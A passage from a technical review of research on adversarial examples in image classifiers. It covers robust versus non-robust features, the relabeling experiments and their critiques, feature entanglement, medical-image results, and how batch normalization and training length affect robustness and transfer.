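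In one version, $t$ was random, so an image's visible content had almost nothing to do with its label. In the other, $t$ was always the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "deer". Only this second version counts against mixtures of robust features and noise being the whole explanation. A network that learned from the robust features would classify an ordinary cat as a "deer", while one that learned from the non-robust features would classify it as a "cat", because the training images labeled "cat" were birds that the attack had given the non-robust features of cats.

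| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes, so a network that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time unless the test set was rebalanced. Neither relabeled training set would teach a network to do this, because random labels are equally common and the permutation gives all the dogs the label of another class. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, with 55% accuracy for random labels and 44% for permuted ones, so they had not merely adapted to a familiar test set.

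To compare the two kinds of features directly, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 networks on a permuted test set, in which "deer" is the correct answer for a cat. The network trained on permuted labels got 16.2% on this test and 43.7% on the ordinary one. In this setup it relied more on the non-robust features than on the robust ones, even though both predicted the training labels. When the researchers computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the new network got 65.5% on the permuted test set and 5.8% on the ordinary one. A change of this size usually cannot switch a robust network's prediction, so the perturbations added few non-robust features of the new class, and the new network learned from the images' visible content.

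The low scores in the table do not mean that robust features are weak, since the experiment deliberately made them useless or misleading.

### The Distill discussion

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt to do so failed. Two commenters who were initially skeptical wrote their own code for the relabeling experiments and found the same effect. One of them also trained networks on the published robust dataset and found them noticeably robust.

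#### Leakage of robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the attack might add a little robust information to the relabeled images. Ilyas and colleagues replied with an example of how it can. In their example, a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by 0.1. If half of the cats and half of the dogs get the new label "cat", the attack raises the feature to 1.1 for those cats and −0.9 for those dogs, for an average of 0.1. The images with the new label "dog" average −0.1. A new network can learn from this small difference, and the same feature separates the classes perfectly on unmodified test images.

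Goh measured leakage with ten linear features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 can be proved by formula. A linear classifier that used only these features, trained on the set with random labels, reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, not the 88% that Goh uses for comparison, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. If accuracy is measured from the 10% that guessing gives, leakage can account for at least a quarter of the effect, and more complex robust features might leak more.

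The same classifier trained on the permuted labels got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In the example above, the permutation labels every cat "dog", and the attack only lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9, so it still points to the wrong answer. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the permuted version for this reason. The permuted result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, despite its lower accuracy, because the random-label result mixes robust and non-robust features. In the original paper, random labels with perturbations from a robust network still gave 25.2%, which fits this reading because those perturbations should contain little besides small shifts in robust features.

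#### Learning from wrong labels without perturbations

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a CIFAR-10 network for two passes through the data, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these errors alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained on the clothing with those labels recognized 91.04% of real digits. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so training on them is a form of distillation, and that the relabeling experiments are a special case of this.

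Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this but see no conflict. If the first network has learned that green backgrounds mean frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network will learn the same association. The second network has then learned a useful feature from the first, which is what they had claimed happens with adversarial examples. But a large area of color is likely to be a robust feature, so learning from mislabeled images does not by itself show whether a network learned robust or non-robust features. The experiment with permuted labels can show this, because robust features lead to the wrong answer there.

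#### Adversarial examples without useful features

If adversarial examples always worked by changing useful features, any large set of them should teach a new network something. Nakkiran built a set that does not. The method uses the network under attack, $f$, and ten others, $f_i$, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Each step lowers

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right],$$

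where $y$ is the original class and $y_{\text{targ}}$ the new one. The first term pushes $f$ toward the new class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the original class. A change that alters a feature all the networks share would raise the second term, so the search favors weaknesses that only $f$ has.

With changes of up to 8/255 per value, these examples fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time but gave the intended wrong answer on a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples did so 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the permuted-label experiment with both kinds:

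| Perturbations ($\ell_\infty$, 8/255) | Ordinary test labels | Permuted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned almost only from their visible content. A 2026 replication by Crawford and colleagues confirmed this. Training with permuted labels gave 33.4% accuracy with ordinary perturbations and 7.8% with Nakkiran's, while random labels gave 62.0% and 11.3%, respectively.

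In the first row of the table, even the ordinary PGD examples led the new network to rely more on robust features than on non-robust ones, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite with $\ell_2$ perturbations of 0.5. In Nakkiran's own $\ell_2$ test, with a radius of 2.5, the new network scored 33.2% on the ordinary labels and 27.3% on the permuted ones. Useful non-robust features appear in all of these experiments, but whether a network prefers them depends on the attack and perhaps on details of training.

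Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that fixing a network's quirks would not remove those examples. They add that Nakkiran's result is consistent with one of their own. When they trained five network designs on the set with permuted labels, the designs that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled by perturbations from the original network. Examples that do not transfer and from which networks learn nothing fit the same pattern.

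A toy problem from Nakkiran shows that a network can end up fragile even when the data contain an excellent robust feature and, on Nakkiran's account, no non-robust ones. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a simple linear classifier can tell black from white even after a change of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

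#### Robust layers in standard networks

Two other comments dealt with wider kinds of robustness and with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the colors and textures of another. Style transfer works well with VGG, an older standard network, and poorly with a standard ResNet. Reiichiro Nakano found that it does work with a robust ResNet. To investigate, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the typical distance between the outputs for two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and of AlexNet, another older network, are almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet, even though both networks as a whole are easy to fool. Standard training can therefore produce robust outputs in early layers that later layers do not preserve. The measure does not test whether these outputs predict the label, so they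 are robust in a looser sense than the definition's.

### Why the robust dataset passes on only some robustness

Nakkiran's quirks may explain the gap between training on the robust dataset and adversarial training. The dataset might transmit the robust features but leave the new network vulnerable to attacks on its own quirks. Crawford and colleagues tested this idea. In their replication, which used a targeted attack and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, a network trained on the robust dataset had 84.5% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network.

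For each successful attack, they then fed the original and the perturbed image to four other networks trained in the same way and measured how much the average output changed. They scaled the result so that 1 is the typical difference between two unmodified images of the classes involved. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited a quirk of one network, and a high score means that it changed something all the networks measure. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so quirks explain little of the gap.

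Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features. They checked this by inverting the network. If it had kept the robust network's features, its inverted images should have resembled their targets, but they looked like their starting images, as they do for a standard network. They judged this by eye, but it agrees with the attack results. Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine how a network computes its answer, and that a new network can find a fragile way to measure the same content. Another possible explanation is that the inversion changed features outside $F_C$, contrary to the assumption behind the random start. In either case, the robust dataset is richer in robust features than ordinary photographs but does not isolate them.

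### Biomedical images

Mouton and colleagues applied the distinction to medical images in 2026. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). All images were 32 by 32 pixels, and every network used the same 16-layer wide residual design.

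For each dataset, they trained a standard network, kept the training images it classified correctly, and perturbed each one toward a randomly chosen class by up to 4/255 per value. They then trained a second network on the perturbed, relabeled images. They also trained a robust network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes both ordinary errors and changes in the output under attack. They scored all the networks by balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that common diagnoses do not dominate.

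The networks trained on relabeled images did much better than chance on all five datasets. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, against 50%. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features alone, but Goh's objection applies here because the labels were random, so some robust information may have leaked in. The objection is weaker for PneumoniaMNIST, which has only two classes. If the new class always differed from the original, random relabeling swapped the two labels, and robust features would have been misleading.

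The comparison between standard and robust networks is more relevant to practice. Mouton and colleagues also tested them on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images after blurring, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions. They give full figures for two of the datasets:

| Network and test images | PathMNIST | OctMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, unmodified | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Robust, unmodified | 76.08% | 72.60% |
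| Standard, corrupted | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Robust, corrupted | 45.78% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, the robust networks were 2 to 12 points worse on unmodified images. On corrupted images they were 8 to 33 points better, except on PneumoniaMNIST. Under AutoAttack at 4/255 they kept between 57% and 74%, while the standard networks and those trained on relabeled images fell to nearly zero. Doubling the radius to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern on unmodified images.

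The definition of a robust feature does not guarantee an advantage under blur or changes in contrast, so the results on corrupted images add new information. They do not prove that robust features caused the advantage, because adversarial training may change a network in other ways too. Mouton and colleagues did not train the standard networks on corrupted images, which could have narrowed the gap, or test scans from a different hospital or machine. They recommend robust networks where image quality is likely to vary and standard ones where new images will closely match the training data.

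## How robust and non-robust features are linked in the image

The relabeling experiments show that standard networks learn useful non-robust features, but not what those features respond to in a photograph. In February 2021, Springer and colleagues proposed that many of them respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features respond to, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of a dog. They call this relationship entanglement. Non-robust features might instead respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to the object.

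### Three types of pattern

Springer and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a measurement that a network makes, from a pattern, which is what it measures. Formally, a pattern is a set of images, such as all images that contain a stop sign. They describe three types:

- **Type A** patterns are large and recognizable, such as a whole dog. Robust features respond to these.
- **Type B** patterns are small components of Type A patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They predict the label, but they look meaningless in isolation and a small perturbation can overwrite them.
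- **Type C** patterns are artifacts that predict the label but are independent of the object. Faint camera noise that happened to be common in photographs of dogs would be an example.

A single non-robust feature can also respond to a combination of object parts and artifacts.

People usually can't tell by looking whether a perturbation targets the texture of a dog's nose or the camera noise in dog photographs, because both look like noise to them. Correlations don't help much either, since both features would occur mostly in pictures labeled "dog". An image that has the robust features of a dog and nothing else typical of dog photographs should distinguish them, because it would contain the nose texture but not the camera noise.

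### A classifier with only non-robust features

The test requires both a classifier that relies only on non-robust features and a set of test images in which only robust features predict the label. If all non-robust features responded to artifacts, the classifier would do no better than guessing on those images.

Springer and colleagues call the first version a zero-robust classifier. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they made ten perturbed copies, one targeted at each class, with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, and labeled each copy with its target class. Every picture appears once under every label, so its visible content doesn't help predict the label. On ImageNet-9, they used one random target per image. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images with standard training.

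They inverted robust networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build the robust dataset, but with test images as the targets. They repeated this with networks whose training radii ranged from 0 (a standard network) to 1.

The zero-robust classifier may still learn some robust features through leakage. The negative-robust classifier is a stricter version that controls for this in the same way as the permuted labels of Ilyas and colleagues. The target is always the next class, so every airplane is labeled "automobile" and robust features lead to the wrong answer. Accuracy above chance must therefore come from features that the perturbation switched to the new class.

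These are the scores on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%:

| Test images | Robust (radius 1/2) | Zero-robust | Negative-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Inverted, radius 0 | 9.9% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Inverted, radius 1/16 | 18.2% | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| Inverted, radius 1/4 | 70.5% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Inverted, radius 1/2 | 86.5% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Inverted, radius 1 | 70.0% | 21.4% | 13.2% |

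On ImageNet-9, Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%, one in nine:

| Test images | Robust (radius 1) | Zero-robust | Negative-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Inverted, radius 0 | 41.9% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Inverted, radius 1/16 | 44.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Inverted, radius 1/4 | 49.0% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Inverted, radius 1/2 | 51.7% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Inverted, radius 1 | 56.0% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

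### How much the CIFAR-10 scores support

At a radius of 1/4, the zero-robust classifier scores 22.1%, more than twice the chance rate. Leaked robust features could explain this entire score, since Goh got 23.5% on ordinary test images from them alone. The case for entanglement therefore rests on the negative-robust classifier, which scores 12.8%.

That is barely above chance, though the difference is probably not a sampling accident. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, evenly divided among the classes, so the accuracy of random guessing would typically vary by only about 0.3 percentage points. A bigger concern is that Springer and colleagues report a single figure for each setting and don't indicate how much it varies between training runs.

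The small margin may understate the effect of entangled features, because the robust features in the test images pull the classifier toward wrong answers. If robust features had no influence, and the classifier guessed whenever entangled features didn't determine its answer, entangled features would need to determine the answer for only about 3% of the images to produce a score of 12.8%. If robust features determined the answer for half of the images, always wrongly, that figure would rise to about 9%. Springer and colleagues therefore treat the score as a lower bound on the accuracy that entangled features can account for. The score does not measure what share of non-robust features respond to parts of objects and what share respond to artifacts, because the test images are meant to contain no useful artifacts.

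The choice of radius also matters. The perturbations in the training set had a radius of 0.5, so they could reverse some features that count as robust at 1/4. A feature of this kind could help the classifier on the inverted images without any entanglement between two different features. The results at 1/2 and 1 avoid this problem, and the negative-robust classifier does slightly better there, with 14.3% and 13.2%. (Springer and colleagues write that it beats chance except at large radii, but their figures are lowest, at about 11%, between 1/32 and 1/8.)

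The inverted images may still contain artifacts. Inversion matches the robust network's whole representation layer, and some units in that layer may respond weakly to an artifact. The search would then copy the artifact into the test image along with the dog. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore modest evidence that some non-robust features respond to parts of meaningful patterns. Springer and colleagues state their conclusion in similar terms ("at least some").

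### The chance level on ImageNet-9

The ImageNet-9 scores at a radius of 1/4, 24.6% and 21.8%, are about twice the chance level of 11.1%, but that baseline may be too low. About 58% of the original ImageNet classes in this dataset are dogs, and if the test set has the same proportions, a classifier can beat 11.1% just by answering "dog" often.

Images inverted from a standard network still look like their starting images, so a robust network should mostly recognize the starting image and miss the target. It does on CIFAR-10, where it scores 9.9%, but on ImageNet-9 it scores 41.9%. Dogs make up 58% of the ImageNet-9 images, and two images picked at random belong to the same class 37% of the time, so most of that score probably comes from dogs paired with other dogs.

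The same thing could explain the negative-robust result. A classifier that answered "dog" for a third of the images, regardless of the target, and spread its other answers evenly would score about 23%. Without a comparison on balanced classes, the ImageNet-9 figures are therefore weak evidence for entanglement.

### Perturbations averaged over many networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for parts of objects in the perturbations. They took 200 ImageNet images from 20 classes and computed untargeted perturbations with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each image per network. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each image.

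A perturbation from one network looks like noise, but the average across networks often shows a faint outline of the object, such as a shark or a frog, with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph lowers the object's contrast. Participants who saw only the averaged perturbations from one of the attacks chose the correct one of the 20 classes 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

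Menn and colleagues also cut the averaged perturbations along the outline of the object and applied each piece separately, changing every affected value by 0.02, or about 5/255. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unmodified images correctly on average. Changing only the object reduced this to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, while changing only the background reduced it to between 61% and 69%. The object perturbations lowered accuracy more even though they covered less area than the background perturbations.

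This is good evidence that perturbations act largely on the object, but weaker evidence that robust and non-robust features are entangled. Anything inside the outline counts as part of the object, including textures that no person would use to recognize it. Averaging also removes whatever differs between networks, which may include many artifacts. A faint negative of a whole frog could be a small shift in a robust feature rather than a change to a non-robust one.

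Targeted perturbations gave more specific results. Averaged perturbations from "hen" to "rooster" made the comb larger and redder, and those from "Siamese cat" to "tiger" turned the fur orange and strengthened the stripes. Menn and colleagues suggest that such changes partly explain why networks can learn from relabeled adversarial examples. However, they chose pairs of similar classes because the networks' perturbations between very different classes, such as car and snake, tend to cancel out. Most pairs in the relabeling experiments are less similar than hen and rooster.

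The pasting experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers indirect support, since misleading fine detail almost never fooled the network when pasted onto a different image. But the network already classified the new images correctly, and they kept their own large shapes, so their correct labels had an advantage. As a control, the researchers recombined each image's fine detail with its own large shapes, and the wrong answer returned in 99.9% of cases. This confirms that cutting and pasting doesn't itself remove the misleading effect, but the control only rebuilds the original image.

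### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Ilyas and colleagues wrote that it is "possible to disentangle" robust from non-robust features in standard datasets. An artifact could in principle be removed without changing the object, but a feature that is part of the object could not. A picture that keeps a dog's nose, for example, also keeps some of the nose's texture, and a new network can rely on that texture. This entanglement would help explain why networks trained on the robust dataset go back to using non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues concluded they do.

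Springer and colleagues suggest that a network might rely on the texture because networks tend to learn simple functions first, and a patch of texture may be simpler to detect than a whole dog. Once detecting the texture has made the loss small, the gradient is small too, so training does little to teach the network the rest. They did not test this explanation.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to separate the features inside the network instead of in the images. They added noise to each unit of the last convolutional layer of an adversarially trained network and measured how much noise each unit could tolerate before the prediction got worse. They classed units that tolerated a lot as robust and the rest as non-robust. On CIFAR-10, using only the non-robust units of one network gave 34.8% accuracy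 on unmodified images and 20.6% under PGD attack. The researchers also generated pictures to show what these units respond to. The pictures had recognizable content and often resembled the class that an attack made the network predict.

The robust units alone reached 99.9% accuracy, while the whole network reached 79.7%. The robust units can score this high because the procedure uses each image's correct label to select them, so the selection already contains information about the label. The split can therefore help analyze images with known labels, but a classifier could not use it on new ones. It is also based on adversarially trained networks, while the entanglement hypothesis is about standard ones.

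*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) assumes that each patch of an image contains either a robust or a non-robust feature, never both, and that all the features are orthogonal. It also assumes that robust features are strong but occur in few patches, while non-robust features are weak but occur in many. Under these assumptions, Li and Li prove that standard training of a two-layer network learns mainly the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. The proof doesn't show that features in photographs are separated this way. A nose, for example, can be either kind of feature, because whether a small perturbation can overwrite it depends on its size and contrast in the picture. Li and Li give an elephant's nose as an example of a robust feature, while Springer and colleagues use a dog's nose to illustrate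 a non-robust one.

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) models each image as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary. In this model, standard training teaches a neuron to detect particular components but also leaves it with small weights on a great many others, which the paper calls a dense mixture. For example, if the dictionary has 10,000 components and the mixture gives each a weight of 0.01, the mixture has a length of 1. An image made of 25 components, each with a strength of 0.2 and a random sign, also has a length of 1, but it typically changes the mixture's output by only about 0.01. A perturbation a tenth as long as the image, aligned with the mixture, changes the output by 0.1, ten times as much.

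In this account, adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves most of the neuron intact. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for two-layer networks on their model data and report similar behavior in deeper ones. When they trained a standard ResNet-34 further with adversarial examples, its robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights changed little. By contrast, the toy model in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) keeps robust and non-robust features separate by construction, and adversarial training drops exactly the non-robust ones.

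The dictionary components in Allen-Zhu and Li's model are at right angles to one another, so when a unit mixes robust and non-robust information, the mixture comes from training rather than from overlap between patterns in the image. Such a unit is therefore not by itself evidence that the image patterns are entangled in the sense of Springer and colleagues.

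## Batch normalization, training time and reliance on robust features

How much a network relies on non-robust features depends partly on choices that engineers make for other reasons. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) studied two of these choices, batch normalization and training length, in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They concluded that batch normalization and long training both shift a network toward non-robust features, and that adversarial perturbations from networks with more robust features transfer better to other networks.

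Batch normalization takes the values a unit produces across the current batch of training images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another.

Most convolutional networks use batch normalization because it makes training faster and more stable. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) also defines layer, instance and group normalization, which compute the mean and standard deviation within a single image rather than across a batch of images. Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a set of channels, and each channel contains one measurement at every position in the image. Layer normalization averages over all the channels, instance normalization over one channel, and group normalization over several.

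### Higher clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same networks with and without batch normalization. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, batch normalization raised the clean accuracy of an eight-layer VGG network from 92.6% to 94.5% but cut its accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack from 27.1% to 10%. In a small MNIST network, adding one normalization layer cut accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9% without improving clean accuracy, which stayed at about 98%.

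Benz and colleagues extended the comparison to larger networks and the other kinds of normalization. Their main attack was 20 steps of PGD with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25. This is a tiny change on ImageNet, about a sixth of one 8-bit step per value if it affects all values equally. These are their results for a ResNet50:

| Normalization | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 28.0% |
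| Batch | 76.5% | 19.5% |
| Group | 74.7% | 20.3% |
| Layer | 71.1% | 17.4% |
| Instance | 68.0% | 13.7% |

Benz and colleagues tested seven combinations of network and dataset, and all four kinds of normalization lowered robust accuracy in every one. Batch and group normalization always raised clean accuracy, while instance normalization lowered it in four of the seven cases and usually gave the lowest robust accuracy too. They suspect that instance normalization removes information about style, such as overall color, which is likely to be robust because changing it takes a large change in pixel values.

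A weak attack gives the opposite ranking. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method at 4/255, a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 kept 51.3% accuracy with batch normalization and 23.3% without it. The one-step attack works well only if the loss is nearly linear around the image, and Benz and colleagues found that the loss is less linear in networks with batch normalization.

The networks without batch normalization might have looked robust only because PGD failed on them for some technical reason. Galloway and colleagues checked this by transferring perturbations between two VGG-11 networks on ImageNet, one with normalization and one without. The network without normalization was also harder to fool with these transferred perturbations. It had 58.8% accuracy on perturbations made for the normalized network, while the normalized network had 42.4% on perturbations made for the other.

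Lower robust accuracy does not by itself show greater reliance on non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that many of the successful small-radius attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network exploited quirks of that one network, and Benz and colleagues also used small radii.

Benz and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence in how networks handle ordinary image corruptions. Adversarial training makes networks better at handling noise but worse at handling fog and low contrast. From this, Benz and colleagues infer that noise mainly damages non-robust features, while fog and low contrast mainly damage robust ones. Their networks with batch normalization did worse under noise and better under fog and low contrast, as expected if these networks rely more on non-robust features. Galloway and colleagues' networks show the same pattern for noise but not for contrast, where batch normalization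 lowered one network's score by 4.4 points and raised another's by 4.9.

One possible mechanism is the division by the standard deviation. If a unit's output has a standard deviation of 0.05, normalization multiplies every change in it by 20, including changes caused by an adversary. The classifier in Ilyas and colleagues' two-direction example was fragile for a similar reason, since it gave a large weight to the direction in which the data hardly varied. The learned multiplier can undo the amplification, but standard training does not particularly encourage this. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), limiting how much the convolutional layers amplify a change may achieve little if the normalization layers can still amplify it, and removing those layers made networks more robust but noticeably less accurate. Galloway and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that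 normalization discards information about how far apart two inputs are.

### Separating usefulness from robustness

A network can have low robust accuracy because it has learned few useful features or because the ones it has learned are fragile. To distinguish these cases, Benz and colleagues treat the network as a set of features and describe it with three quantities. Clean accuracy measures the set's usefulness, and robust accuracy measures its robust usefulness. The third quantity, which they call robustness, should reflect the ratio of robust to non-robust features, regardless of the total number of features.

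Nobody can count these features directly, so Benz and colleagues measure how steady the gradient of the loss is around an image. They call the measure local input gradient similarity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G(x)^\top G(x+\nu)}{\lVert G(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert G(x+\nu)\rVert_2}\right].$$

Here $G(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image $x$, and $\nu$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the original and noisy images. It equals 1 if the noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular.

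During standard training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the similarity fell steadily and was always much lower with batch normalization than without it. During adversarial training, it stayed close to 1, and normalization had little effect on it or on robust accuracy. Changing the network's width, depth or optimizer made little difference. Fixup, a way of setting the starting weights so that deep networks can train without normalization, gave about the same clean accuracy as batch normalization and a higher similarity. Training a network to keep its similarity high made its robust accuracy much higher and hardly changed its clean accuracy.

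These results link steady gradients to robust accuracy, but a steady gradient does not imply robust features. For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient for a given label always points in the same direction, so the similarity is exactly 1 whatever the weights are. The standard classifier on the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues therefore scores 1, even though it relies mostly on the weak, non-robust features. The measure describes how smooth a network's gradients are, and its connection to the ratio of robust to non-robust features is an assumption.

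### Which features a network learns first

The decline in similarity led Benz and colleagues to propose that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later. To test this without relying on gradients, they used versions of the datasets that Ilyas and colleagues devised.

A ResNet18 without batch normalization never did better than guessing (10% accuracy) when trained on perturbed images with random labels, where non-robust features are nearly the only useful ones. With batch normalization, it stayed at 10% for about 25 passes through the data and then began to learn. Non-robust features were thus hard to learn at all without normalization, at least with Benz and colleagues' training settings.

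They then built a dataset in which the two kinds of features indicate different classes. It resembles the set with permuted labels, except that the starting images came from a robust dataset and the new label was the previous class in the list. For example, an image with the robust features of a cat received the non-robust features of a bird and the label "bird". A network trained on this dataset relies on robust features if it classifies an ordinary cat as "bird", and on non-robust features if it outputs "cat".

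With batch normalization, the network followed the robust features first. The share of test images on which its prediction matched those features peaked at around 80% within a few passes through the data, then dropped sharply. The share matching the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without normalization, the network followed the robust features throughout. Benz and colleagues saw similar curves on the perturbed images with permuted labels.

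This is their best evidence that normalization and training time affect which features a network uses, because robust and non-robust features lead to different predictions. But a robust dataset does not fully isolate robust features, so some early predictions counted as robust may have come from non-robust features of the same class.

Benz and colleagues also interpret the sharp drop as forgetting, but the experiment cannot confirm this. An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both kinds of features, and the network makes only one prediction. The robust features could remain in the network with their weights unchanged while a growing number of non-robust features had a larger combined effect on the prediction.

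Theory gives some support for the order of learning. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* analyzes extremely wide networks with small learning rates, whose training a fixed table of similarities between images (the neural tangent kernel) describes almost exactly. The table splits the network's output into separate components, which the paper treats as features. After training time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the network has fitted a fraction

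$$1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

of component $i$, where $\lambda_i$ is a number (an eigenvalue) that the table determines. Suppose one component's eigenvalue is 100 times another's. By the time the network has fitted 99% of the first, it has fitted less than 5% of the second. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images of cars and airplanes, the components with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, so these networks learn robust features early. The first few components also looked much the same across seven network designs.

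In this theory, each component only grows toward its final value, so a network never loses one it has learned. A drop like the one Benz and colleagues observed would have to come from other components outweighing the robust ones. The theory does not hold exactly for practical networks, because their kernel changes during training, and they may also lose components.

A network's first layers can become less robust during training even when its deeper layers do not. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet-18's layer outputs for clean images with those for corrupted versions of the same images. The two grew less similar in the first layers as training went on, while the deeper layers showed no steady decline. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and stopped updating its first layers early, its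 accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. This shows that late training of the first layers somewhat reduces robustness to natural corruptions such as noise and blur, but the test did not include adversarial perturbations.

### Transfer from networks without normalization

If networks share robust features more than non-robust ones, perturbations from a network that relies on robust features should transfer better. Robust features can also be attacked, because a feature that withstands changes within one radius can fail at a larger one.

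Benz and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet and applied them to five other architectures. They used a basic attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step several times.

| Source network | Mean success rate on the other five |
|---|---|
| Standard, with batch normalization | 69% |
| Standard, without normalization | 89% |
| Robust ($\ell_2$ training radius 3), with batch normalization | 97% |

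The success rate is the share of images on which the attack works against the second network. Removing normalization raised the success rate most against Inception-v3, from 34% to 72%. With a VGG19 as the source, the mean success rate rose from 42% to 58%. Three more elaborate attacks gave the same ranking of networks with and without normalization.

Stopping training early also improved transfer. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from a ResNet18 transferred much better after the first few passes through the data, then gradually worse as training continued. The pattern on ImageNet was similar.

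Benz and colleagues also inverted five VGG16 networks that differed only in normalization and had each network classify the others' inverted images. The four normalized networks recognized the target class in 66% to 79% of the images from the network without normalization. The other four networks recognized it in 46% to 59% of the images from the network with batch normalization. When all five networks were robust, the ranges were 76% to 83% for images from the network without normalization and 79% to 85% for images from the one with batch normalization, so removing batch normalization no longer gave an advantage.

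### Shared features or smoother gradients

Shared robust features would explain these results, but smoother gradients might too. Networks without normalization have smoother gradients, and this alone may help a perturbation transfer, because the attack depends less on fine details of one network's loss. Removing normalization changes the gradients and may also change the features, and measuring local input gradient similarity does not separate the two changes.

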